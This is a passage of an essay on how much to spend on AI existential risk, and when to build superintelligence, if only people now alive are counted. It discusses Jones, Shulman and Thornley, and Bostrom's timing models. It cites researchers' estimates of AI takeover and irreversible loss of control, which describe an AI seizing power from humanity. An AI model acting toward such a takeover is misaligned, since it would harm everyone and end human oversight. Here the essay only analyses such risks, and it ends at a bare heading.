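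A second argument for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on predicting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to occur about once a century, or with a risk of about 1% a year. Lowering that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make the same argument about AI, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened.

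The package looks much less impressive when compared with bednets. Reducing the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 points would save five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. With the higher estimate of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. Even if $400 billion removed the entire risk for the decade, it would save 92.5 million people at about $4,300 each, which is still no better than nets. Some parts of the package could be far more cost-effective than the average. For instance, if the $10 billion for AI produced a tenth of the cautious estimate of 0.1 points, it would lower the risk by 10^-5 per $1 billion, which is the figure Greaves and MacAskill assume.

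Governments can also share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would achieve the same 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk for $1 trillion. On their cautious assumptions, that would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could each pay a share and get benefits worth more than they paid, since a global catastrophe would kill their citizens too.

### How much of national income to spend on AI

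The economist Charles Jones considers only the risk from AI, and asks how much it would be best to spend on reducing it rather than whether one package of measures passes a cost-benefit test. He was prompted by the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones concedes that nobody has shown that the US spent the right amount on Covid.

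Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the government's valuation of a life at $10 million. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head (about $85,000), to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is the value of removing the risk completely, so Jones also needs to know how much of the risk spending can remove.

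In Jones's main scenario, the risk from AI is 1% and arrives once, at the end of a decade. Half of this risk is unavoidable. Spending the equivalent of one year's national output halves the other half, which lowers the total from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's output would halve the avoidable risk again. Giving no weight to future generations, Jones calculates the level of spending at which people value another dollar of consumption as much as the extra safety it could buy. The result is 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

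Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

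Jones's main result is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. In slides for a talk in August 2025, he summarised the scenario as one where spending a year's output cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's output per person is about $85,000. Spending the first year's output therefore costs over three times what it is worth, and further spending achieves less. Over the whole decade, spending the recommended 15.8% of output a year comes to about $40 million for each American life saved.

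Jones's model seems to count the safety people gain from ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption they give up. Correcting this has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten, so the corrected figures can be read from Jones's results for smaller risks. He finds that optimal spending is zero at a 0.1% risk, so the corrected figure for his main scenario, a 1% risk, is also zero. At a 0.5% risk he finds that it is 8.3% of output a year, which becomes the corrected figure for a 5% risk.

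A 5% risk is not an unusual assumption, since it is the median in several of the surveys of AI researchers, although those questions did not ask about the next ten years. Jones's broad conclusion that selfish people should pay a lot for safety from AI can therefore survive the correction, but only if the risk is higher than his main scenario assumes or the spending is more effective. His average of 8.1% comes from the same formula, so it is probably also too high.

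More effective spending may be the easier of the two to defend. American output is about $31 trillion a year, so Jones's main scenario implies that $1 billion lowers the risk by about 8 × 10^-8, less than a hundredth of the 10^-5 that Greaves and MacAskill assume. Scale explains part of the difference. If every $1 billion lowered the risk by 10^-5, $100 billion would remove the entire 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill started from. Returns must therefore fall long before a country has spent a year's output, and Jones was modelling sums of that size.

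His slides end with a more modest proposal of $100 billion, a third of 1% of output. At $10 million a life, this spending breaks even if it saves 10,000 Americans in expectation, which requires lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that is about 1/330 of it. On the curve in his main scenario, $100 billion would achieve only about a third of the required reduction. But the curve doesn't account for the likelihood that a few cheap projects would come first and do most of the good, so a government starting from very little spending could reasonably hope to do better.

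### Later dangers and later dollars

The $12,500 estimate for AI safety would be less favourable if it accounted for people dying of other causes or growing older before a catastrophe. It assumes that all 8 billion people now alive will still be alive when the catastrophe comes, but Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers a whole century. If people have 40 years left on average and the danger is spread evenly over 100 years, then on average only 40% of them would still be alive when a catastrophe happened, which raises the cost per life to about $31,000. They would also be older by then and have fewer years to lose.

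Counting only people alive today lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe less if the catastrophe would come soon. Shulman and Thornley found that 80% of the years lost in a catastrophe ten years from now would belong to people already alive. The reduction is also smaller for someone who includes everyone who will be born whatever we do. If only people alive today count, the date of a catastrophe matters almost as much as its probability, whereas with 10^24 future lives, a delay of a few decades hardly affected the value of preventing one.

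The other omission is money that others will spend anyway. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but expects tens or hundreds of billions to follow over the next few decades. A new donation comes on top of all that spending, and the commenter thinks each dollar at that point probably achieves 10 to 100 times less than in the first $1 billion. If the first $1 billion lowers the risk by 10^-5, saving a life with a new donation costs between $125,000 and $1.25 million. The commenter accepts that a donor who cares only about people now alive could then easily prefer bednets.

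The same commenter nevertheless thinks governments should do far more, and values a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at $16.5 trillion. If that reduction cost less than $165 billion, its benefits would be over 100 times its cost. At $165 billion, it would also save 80 million people worldwide for about $2,000 each, half the cost of saving them with bednets. AI safety would have to be about six times as effective as Greaves and MacAskill assume to reach that price, though about three times as effective would be enough to match bednets for people alive today.

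### What the smaller calculation still needs

Counting only people alive today makes most of the earlier disputes irrelevant. Nobody has to estimate how many planets humans could settle or how many children people will have in 2300, or decide whether a computer could be conscious or whether the time of perils will end. A reader who thinks that failing to create a happy person is no loss can accept every step of the argument. Thorstad's objection that humanity will still face danger in later centuries loses nearly all its force, since people now alive won't live to face it.

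Counting only people alive today also limits the stakes to about 8 billion lives. This prevents anything like Pascal's mugging, because nobody can justify a project with a negligible chance of success by claiming that it would save ever more people. Bostrom valued a 10^-20 reduction in existential risk at 10^20 lives or more, using his largest estimate of the number of future lives. For the present population, the same reduction is worth less than a billionth of a life, and even at $14.2 million a life the American government should pay about a tenth of a cent for it.

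The calculation still needs estimates of the risk and of how much spending can reduce it. Both are as uncertain as before, but mistakes in them now matter much more. With N at 10^24, AI safety spending would still have matched bednets even if Greaves and MacAskill had overestimated its effect by a factor of 40 trillion. With 8 billion people, it already falls short of bednets, and if they overestimated its effect by a factor of 50, it also fails the American government's test, at least when that government counts only its own citizens. A project that raises the risk does harm on either calculation.

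If only people alive today count, the donor with $10,000 who buys a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving all 8 billion of them saves 0.8 lives in expectation. The same gift would save two or three people from malaria. She no longer has to decide whether to discount tiny probabilities, because the malaria gift saves more lives in expectation even without a discount.

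## Why advocates turned to present-day lives, and who objected

On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a donor who counts only people alive today should buy bednets rather than fund AI safety. Since 2022, several prominent advocates of work on AI risk have still based their case on those 8 billion people and said little or nothing about future generations. Most of them think the risk is far greater than the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume, which changes the comparison with bednets.

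### From future generations to everyone you know

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, wanted a simpler way to introduce newcomers to effective altruism. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argued that most of what the movement recommends is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He called discussion of future generations an "unnecessary distraction" in introductory material. Nanda was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy for person-affecting views and didn't really identify as a longtermist, but he found that these disagreements had almost no effect on what he should do.

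Two months later, Scott Alexander made a similar case to a larger audience. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022) cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates were right, Alexander wrote, unaligned AI might kill any reader under about 50 and everyone they knew. He considered it inefficient to start by asking that reader to care about descendants in the year 30,000. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagreed about what to do in practice. The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached much the same view that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, whose subtitle recommends curbing existential risk "even without big philosophy ideas".

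In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither the statement nor the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions future generations, though the release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The statement gives no reasons for worrying about extinction, so people who disagreed about future lives could all sign it.

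Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in 2025. Yudkowsky had once written that existential risk outweighs other causes because of the value of future galaxies, but he and Soares used the book's title to warn readers about their own deaths. In a review, Lawfare said the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Readers can try to answer all three without deciding whether it is a loss when a possible person never exists.

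Paul Christiano made the most alarming statements in November 2026. He had helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he warned in Toronto of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), who quotes him at greater length in *Driverless*, reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

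Christiano does not mention future generations in any of these remarks. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and said that even if they survived it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a September statement in which he had warned of an "irreversible" loss of control. An irreversible loss would also harm everyone born later, so his concern still fits the definition of existential risk.

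### Higher risks and nearer dates

Advocates could leave future people out mainly because estimates of the risk were higher. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. The table uses that assumption, counts only the 8 billion people now alive and varies the size of the risk.

| Risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
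|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

Bednets cost about $4,000 per life saved, so AI safety saves more lives per dollar once the risk exceeds roughly 0.3%. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is below that threshold, but Nanda's minimum of 1% is above it. Someone who accepts his 10–20% can prefer AI safety to bednets without counting 10^14 future lives, provided that $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk.

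That condition matters as much as the estimate of risk. If the next $1 billion achieves only a hundredth as much as the first, the cost at a 10% risk is again $12,500 per life saved, which is more than bednets cost. A very high risk can also be very hard to reduce. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

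Preventing a catastrophe is worth more to people alive today if it would happen sooner, but the size of the risk matters more. Nearly everyone now alive would live to see a catastrophe within three years, so preventing it is worth about two and a half times as much to them as removing an equal risk spread evenly over the century. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 10% makes prevention a hundred times as valuable.

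Forecasts have changed a lot since Alexander relied on an even chance of transformative AI by 2052. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for an actual takeover. These are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. But anyone who shares them has an urgent reason to act that doesn't depend on how many people might live around other stars.

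Fear for one's own life is a weak reason to donate. If $1 billion lowers existential risk by 10^-5, a gift of $10,000 lowers the donor's own chance of dying by one in ten billion. At $14.2 million for a statistical life, that reduction is worth about a seventh of a cent to her. She might sensibly vote for a government programme to protect herself, because everyone else's taxes would also help lower her risk. But to justify the gift, she has to care about the other 8 billion people whose risk it lowers.

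### Avoiding Pascal and keeping the public's support

Leaving out future people also protects advocates from the comparison with Pascal's mugging. Brennan thinks people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 with practice, but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Brennan calls those who multiplied far smaller chances by the size of the future "very silly people".

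MIRI had disowned Pascalian reasoning long before 2022, so the wish to avoid the comparison cannot by itself explain the timing. Public acceptability may have mattered more by then, as longtermism was attracting attention outside philosophy. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the New Republic's hostile review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, objected that longtermism requires sacrifices in the present because money and talent are limited. Alexander hoped that talking about existential risk instead would keep advocates from being accused of lacking empathy for people suffering now.

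MacAskill offered some evidence against Alexander's view in a reply under his post. He said that when the research group Rethink tested messages on educated members of the public, longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular. One of the three most popular messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". When participants said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this last result showed much. The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited a year later suggests that concern about AI was growing, but it doesn't show which reason for concern is more persuasive.

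### The argument that overshoots

Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives is unsuitable for democratic governments even if it is sound. They say it "overshoots" because it supports not only spending more on preventing catastrophe but also imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk.

Counting future lives quickly produces unmanageable sums. If N, the number of future lives, is 10^14, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. An American government that valued each of those lives at $14.2 million, and didn't discount the future, should be willing to pay $14.2 trillion for that reduction, nearly half of what the country produces in a year. If N is 10^16, the figure is $1,420 trillion, or about 46 years of output. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $400 billion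 and is supposed to lower the risk of catastrophe by 100,000 times as much.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a longtermist government would not run out of useful things to buy, and they name several expensive projects. The government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending that does little to prevent extinction, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive living people of cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley conclude that any democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens.

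Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test, and that longtermists make this their political goal. They claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. This is plausible while governments spend so little, because the cheapest and most effective measures would pass both a cost-benefit test and a longtermist one. It becomes less certain as the remaining options grow more expensive. A refuge built to restart civilisation, for example, does little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade citizens to pay for refuges willingly, after which the government could legitimately build them.

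They also warn against mixing the two methods. Some longtermists have included future lives when calculating a project's cost per life saved, then compared the result with what governments normally pay to save a life. Almost any project looks like a bargain by that standard. Governments that funded them all would spend far more than most of their citizens would accept, even though each project had apparently passed an ordinary test.

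### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, denied that longtermism has to overshoot. He argued that on many moral views, it is especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and that the reasons can concern the past as well as the future. He borrows the idea of a partnership between generations from the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke. Someone who feels bound by this partnership may be unwilling to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of Ord's book *The Precipice* describes a related argument, that we can repay our ancestors for keeping the world safe for us by keeping it safe for our descendants.

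These duties don't grow with the number of future people. A person who wants to keep faith with her ancestors has the same reason to prevent extinction whether the future would hold 10^14 lives or 10^52, so she can care a great deal about preventing it without being willing to sacrifice everything else to do so.

Ord then defended longtermists who do count every future person equally. Most people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, yet they don't conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept similar limits, give some weight to other moral views, or simply propose policies that have a chance of being adopted. In *The Precipice*, Ord recommended multiplying the world's spending on reducing existential risk by at least 100, until it exceeds what people spend on ice cream. He suggested 1% of world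 output as a possible longer-term target.

He compared this with Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which costs about 1–2% of American output for one year. But the package is meant to last a decade, so its annual cost is about 0.13% of output. Ord's longer-term target is nearly eight times that share. It would still leave 99% of output for everything else, so it hardly supports the charge that he wants to impoverish the living.

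Shulman and Thornley replied that they were criticizing the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the enormous number of possible future people. They accepted that other arguments need not overshoot, but doubted that governments could use them to decide how much risk a project must remove for each $1 billion. A duty to one's ancestors has no price, but governments could ask citizens how much they would pay to keep humanity going, just as they already ask what people would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley's plan for refuges already allows for that, so their position is closer to Ord's than the word "overshoots" suggests.

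### Whether ranking AI first still needs future people

A post on the EA Forum in August 2022 challenged Nanda and Alexander more directly by calculating what work on existential risk would achieve for people now alive. It started from Ord's 10% risk of an AI catastrophe and assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would reduce that risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. This would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. GiveWell's charities saved a life for about $4,500 at the time, and a very rough estimate for animal welfare was $450 for the equivalent of one human life.

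AI safety came first in this comparison, at a twelfth of the cost of GiveWell's charities. The post nevertheless concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Its author also found the opposite conclusion suspiciously convenient, because it would be surprising if the same cause came first for people who value future lives equally and for people who don't value them at all.

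Nanda's two thresholds don't resolve this objection because they concern only the size of the danger, and a donor also needs to know how much of it her money would remove. Alexander had already made a guess about that. He calculated that a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse was worth as much as saving 7,000 living people, which ordinary charities could do for $30 million. He guessed that the same money spent on existential risk would probably buy a much better chance. His break-even point works out to a chance of about 3.3 × 10^-5 per $1 billion, more than three times the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI safety. He may well be right if the risk is 10%, but nobody has measured how much such spending reduces it.

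In the discussion that followed, Alexander doubted that such a rough calculation mattered to any real decision. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not compare numbers of healthy years. He said that whatever longtermism he held rested on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

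The post's author replied that this reason was missing from Alexander's original argument, and that it felt somewhat dishonest to recruit people to work on existential risk without telling them about it. The complaint is a strong one if AI ranks ahead of other causes only because of the missing reason. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI safety matches bednets only if extinction is about three times as bad as 8 billion deaths. Someone could think extinction is that bad for Ord's reasons, without estimating N, but they would be relying on more than the deaths of people now alive. One commenter thought that making existential risk the top priority probably required valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

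Giving the reason most likely to persuade an audience isn't deceptive if that reason is true and supports the request. Nanda says openly that he holds the moral views his argument appeals to. Shulman and Thornley set out their political strategy in print, and want longtermists to commit to following cost-benefit analysis in politics rather than using it as a first step towards larger demands. Alexander thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so. As a compromise, he suggested that everyone else start with the danger of a catastrophe soon and mention future generations a few steps later.

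In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill raised a practical worry about persuading people to support a means when the persuader really cares about the end. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help animals. Someone who joins the field only because AI seems about to kill them may leave if AI progress slows. Another recruit, who cares about the present generation but thinks the danger is small, may decide that advanced AI should arrive sooner because it could make their own life very long and happy.

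### Who still argues from the size of the future

The older argument remains in use, especially among philosophers. The collection *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), includes Shulman and Thornley's chapter and another that restates the case from future lives. In a working paper version of the latter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) treat 10^16 as a typical low estimate of the expected number of future lives and put only 10^8 of them in the next hundred years. The 10^8 figure is about a hundred times too small, since roughly 130 million babies are born every year, but correcting it would still leave more than 99.999% of the lives beyond the next century.

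Greaves and Tarsney share some of the concern about overshooting. They argue that the standard case establishes only what they call minimal longtermism, which might redirect less than 2% of world output to technological dangers such as AI and engineered diseases. Under a more expansive version, further long-term projects would still be worthwhile even after society had devoted more than half of its output to them. They consider the arguments for this version much more speculative, and note that some people would take a demand for 80% of world output as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong.

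Greaves and Tarsney also discuss the suggestion by Nanda, Alexander and Yglesias that "existential risk" is a more useful idea than "longtermism". They agree that it would be more informative to talk about technological risks directly if reducing them is the only effective way to improve the far future. But they point out that people who suggest this often assume, without argument, that it is the only way or the most important one.

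MacAskill rejects that assumption, which helps explain why he still writes about the far future when others have stopped. He and Guive Assadi, his co-author on *Beyond Existential Risk* according to Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, are concerned with permanent decisions, including who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space. A bad decision might kill nobody now alive and do the present generation very little harm. It would mainly harm people who live under it later, and an argument based only on present-day lives would leave out their losses.

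## How counting only living people changes the advice on AI

People who count every future life and people who count only those now alive may both want more spending on AI safety, yet disagree about how soon to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might invent medicines that would save many of them. Those deaths are a reason to hurry if only living people count, but a small change in the risk of extinction matters far more than they do if future lives count too and there could be 10^16 of them.

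Bostrom noticed this conflict in a 2003 article. He argued that total utilitarians should accept millions of years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but he also considered utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. He thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that might let people then alive enjoy the wealth of a settled universe, perhaps for billions of years. Those people would miss out if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

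### Forty years or 1,400 years

Bostrom (2026) quantifies that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who warn about AI often use.

His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he supposes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. With it, he supposes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

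(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 is the yearly risk of death before launch, m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. In the example, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

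The limit on risk depends heavily on how far medicine extends life. If superintelligence could not stop ageing but increased people's remaining years from 40 to 60, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If people could live for a billion years, the limit would be 99.999996%. As in the devil's trades, a long enough life makes up for almost certain death, even though this calculation leaves out future generations.

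Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very dangerous. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) presented it as something he says AI could eventually help achieve, while noting that the estimate was theoretical.

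### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom's second model includes it. The risk starts at p0, and safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. The delay that gives living people the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately.

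If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%. During that year about 2.5% of people die of other causes, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only 8.1 months.

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each column keeps the changes from the columns to its left.

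| Risk if launched now | Years of life only | 3% yearly discount | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

At a 3% discount rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years about 18. If the choice is between launching AI now and never launching it, discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. A better life after launch favours launching sooner. Bostrom also includes diminishing returns to extra years of life, based on studies of how people value them. These make the gamble less attractive, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying today.

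Even in the last column, the risks that remain at launch are high. Someone who starts with a 50% risk and waits 8.4 years launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If safety research could halve the risk every year, the best delay would be 3.6 years and the remaining risk about 4%.

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If only years of life are counted and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy is to launch at once when the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best delay is 2.6 years at 50% a year, but only 9.5 months at 99%, because the work is soon done. Nobody knows which rate is realistic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper that cites Bostrom's, is about how to pace AI development under this uncertainty.

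A reader on LessWrong suspected that the assumed 1,400-year lifespan drove the results, and that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true of the first model but not the second. With a billion years, the best delay in the 20% example shrinks from eight months to about five. Once the extended life is much longer than a present-day one, lengthening it further hardly changes the best delay, which then depends mainly on people's chance of living to receive it.

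### The same choice for a total utilitarian

Under the total view, the best delay in the 20% example is much longer. If the population after a successful launch stays steady for a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of the future. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting remains worthwhile for about 160 years, by which time everyone now alive would probably be dead.

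That calculation leaves out the danger that something else destroys humanity during the wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) includes it. As Bostrom summarises the result, humanity should launch when another year of waiting would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as it adds in risk from everything else. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay in the example falls from 160 years to about 29, with a risk at launch of about 1%. Someone who counts only living people would launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%.

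Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that larger gambles are rational for selfish actors, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 30% to 15% could persuade a developer who cares only about people now alive to launch immediately, even though a total utilitarian would still want to wait decades.

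### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research will advance at a constant rate. Researchers now have to guess what the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, will be like. Once they have one, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of rapid progress followed by diminishing returns.

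In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the best policy is to pause for 9.4 months after reaching AGI. If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best policy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

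A LessWrong commenter compared this strategy to driving towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. It works only if the people in charge stop, and Bostrom acknowledges that safety tests have value only if decision-makers are willing to act on them. He also writes that the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals. A company acting alone could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead, so the pause would require an agreement between companies or governments.

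Bostrom is wary of such agreements. A moratorium might drive research into secret programmes or less careful countries, exempt the military, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI would advance explosively when it ended. One commenter replied that most of these are ways a pause could fail, not harms from a successful one. That is fair, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

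### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, digital minds and other considerations that most people would find strange. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note introducing the LessWrong version, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

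When readers challenged him, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he did not endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more complex moral view, and that ethics may be easier to study one component at a time. He pointed out that his 2003 and 2013 articles had examined the opposite perspective in the same way.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI, found these disclaimers infuriating. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that this follows from a view Bostrom is only exploring. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for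 what they choose to publish first, especially if the analysis they postpone might come too late.

Working out what a single moral view implies is ordinary philosophy, and Bostrom states his restriction in the paper's subtitle. But he omits it in some places where it matters, such as his conclusion, which calls surgery the appropriate comparison. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that readers would take such sentences as general advice. The surgery comparison works only if the patient stands for all the people now alive. A 20% risk of dying in surgery looks far less reasonable if the patient is humanity, which could survive for millions of years without the operation.

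### Who gets the longer lives

Bostrom's models assume an average person, but how long it makes sense to wait varies from person to person. In the 20% example, the formula gives a delay of about four years for someone with 60 years left to live. Someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, even if the risk were 48%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore set an earlier date.

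He considers the objection that people who have reached 70 or so have already had a full life and gain little from more years. He thinks this confuses age itself with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even today, over two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or more in one study were unwilling to give up more than one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

The models also assume that everyone gets the treatment. A LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by around four and a half hours, and a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 1 in 80,000. If instead 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for the usual 40, the average would still rise at any risk up to 25%, but the other 99% would face that risk of death for no benefit. Bostrom discusses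 at length who gains from an early date, but leaves broader questions about sharing the benefits outside his analysis.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the fraction of people who die. His first model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, if any survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would consider the certain death of 97% monstrous. But it would leave 240 million survivors, so anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think a 97% chance of extinction even worse, for the reason Parfit gave about the two nuclear wars.

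Bostrom answered that the first model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Someone might reject the second deal for these reasons, but none of them is a reason to accept the first.

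### The promised medicine

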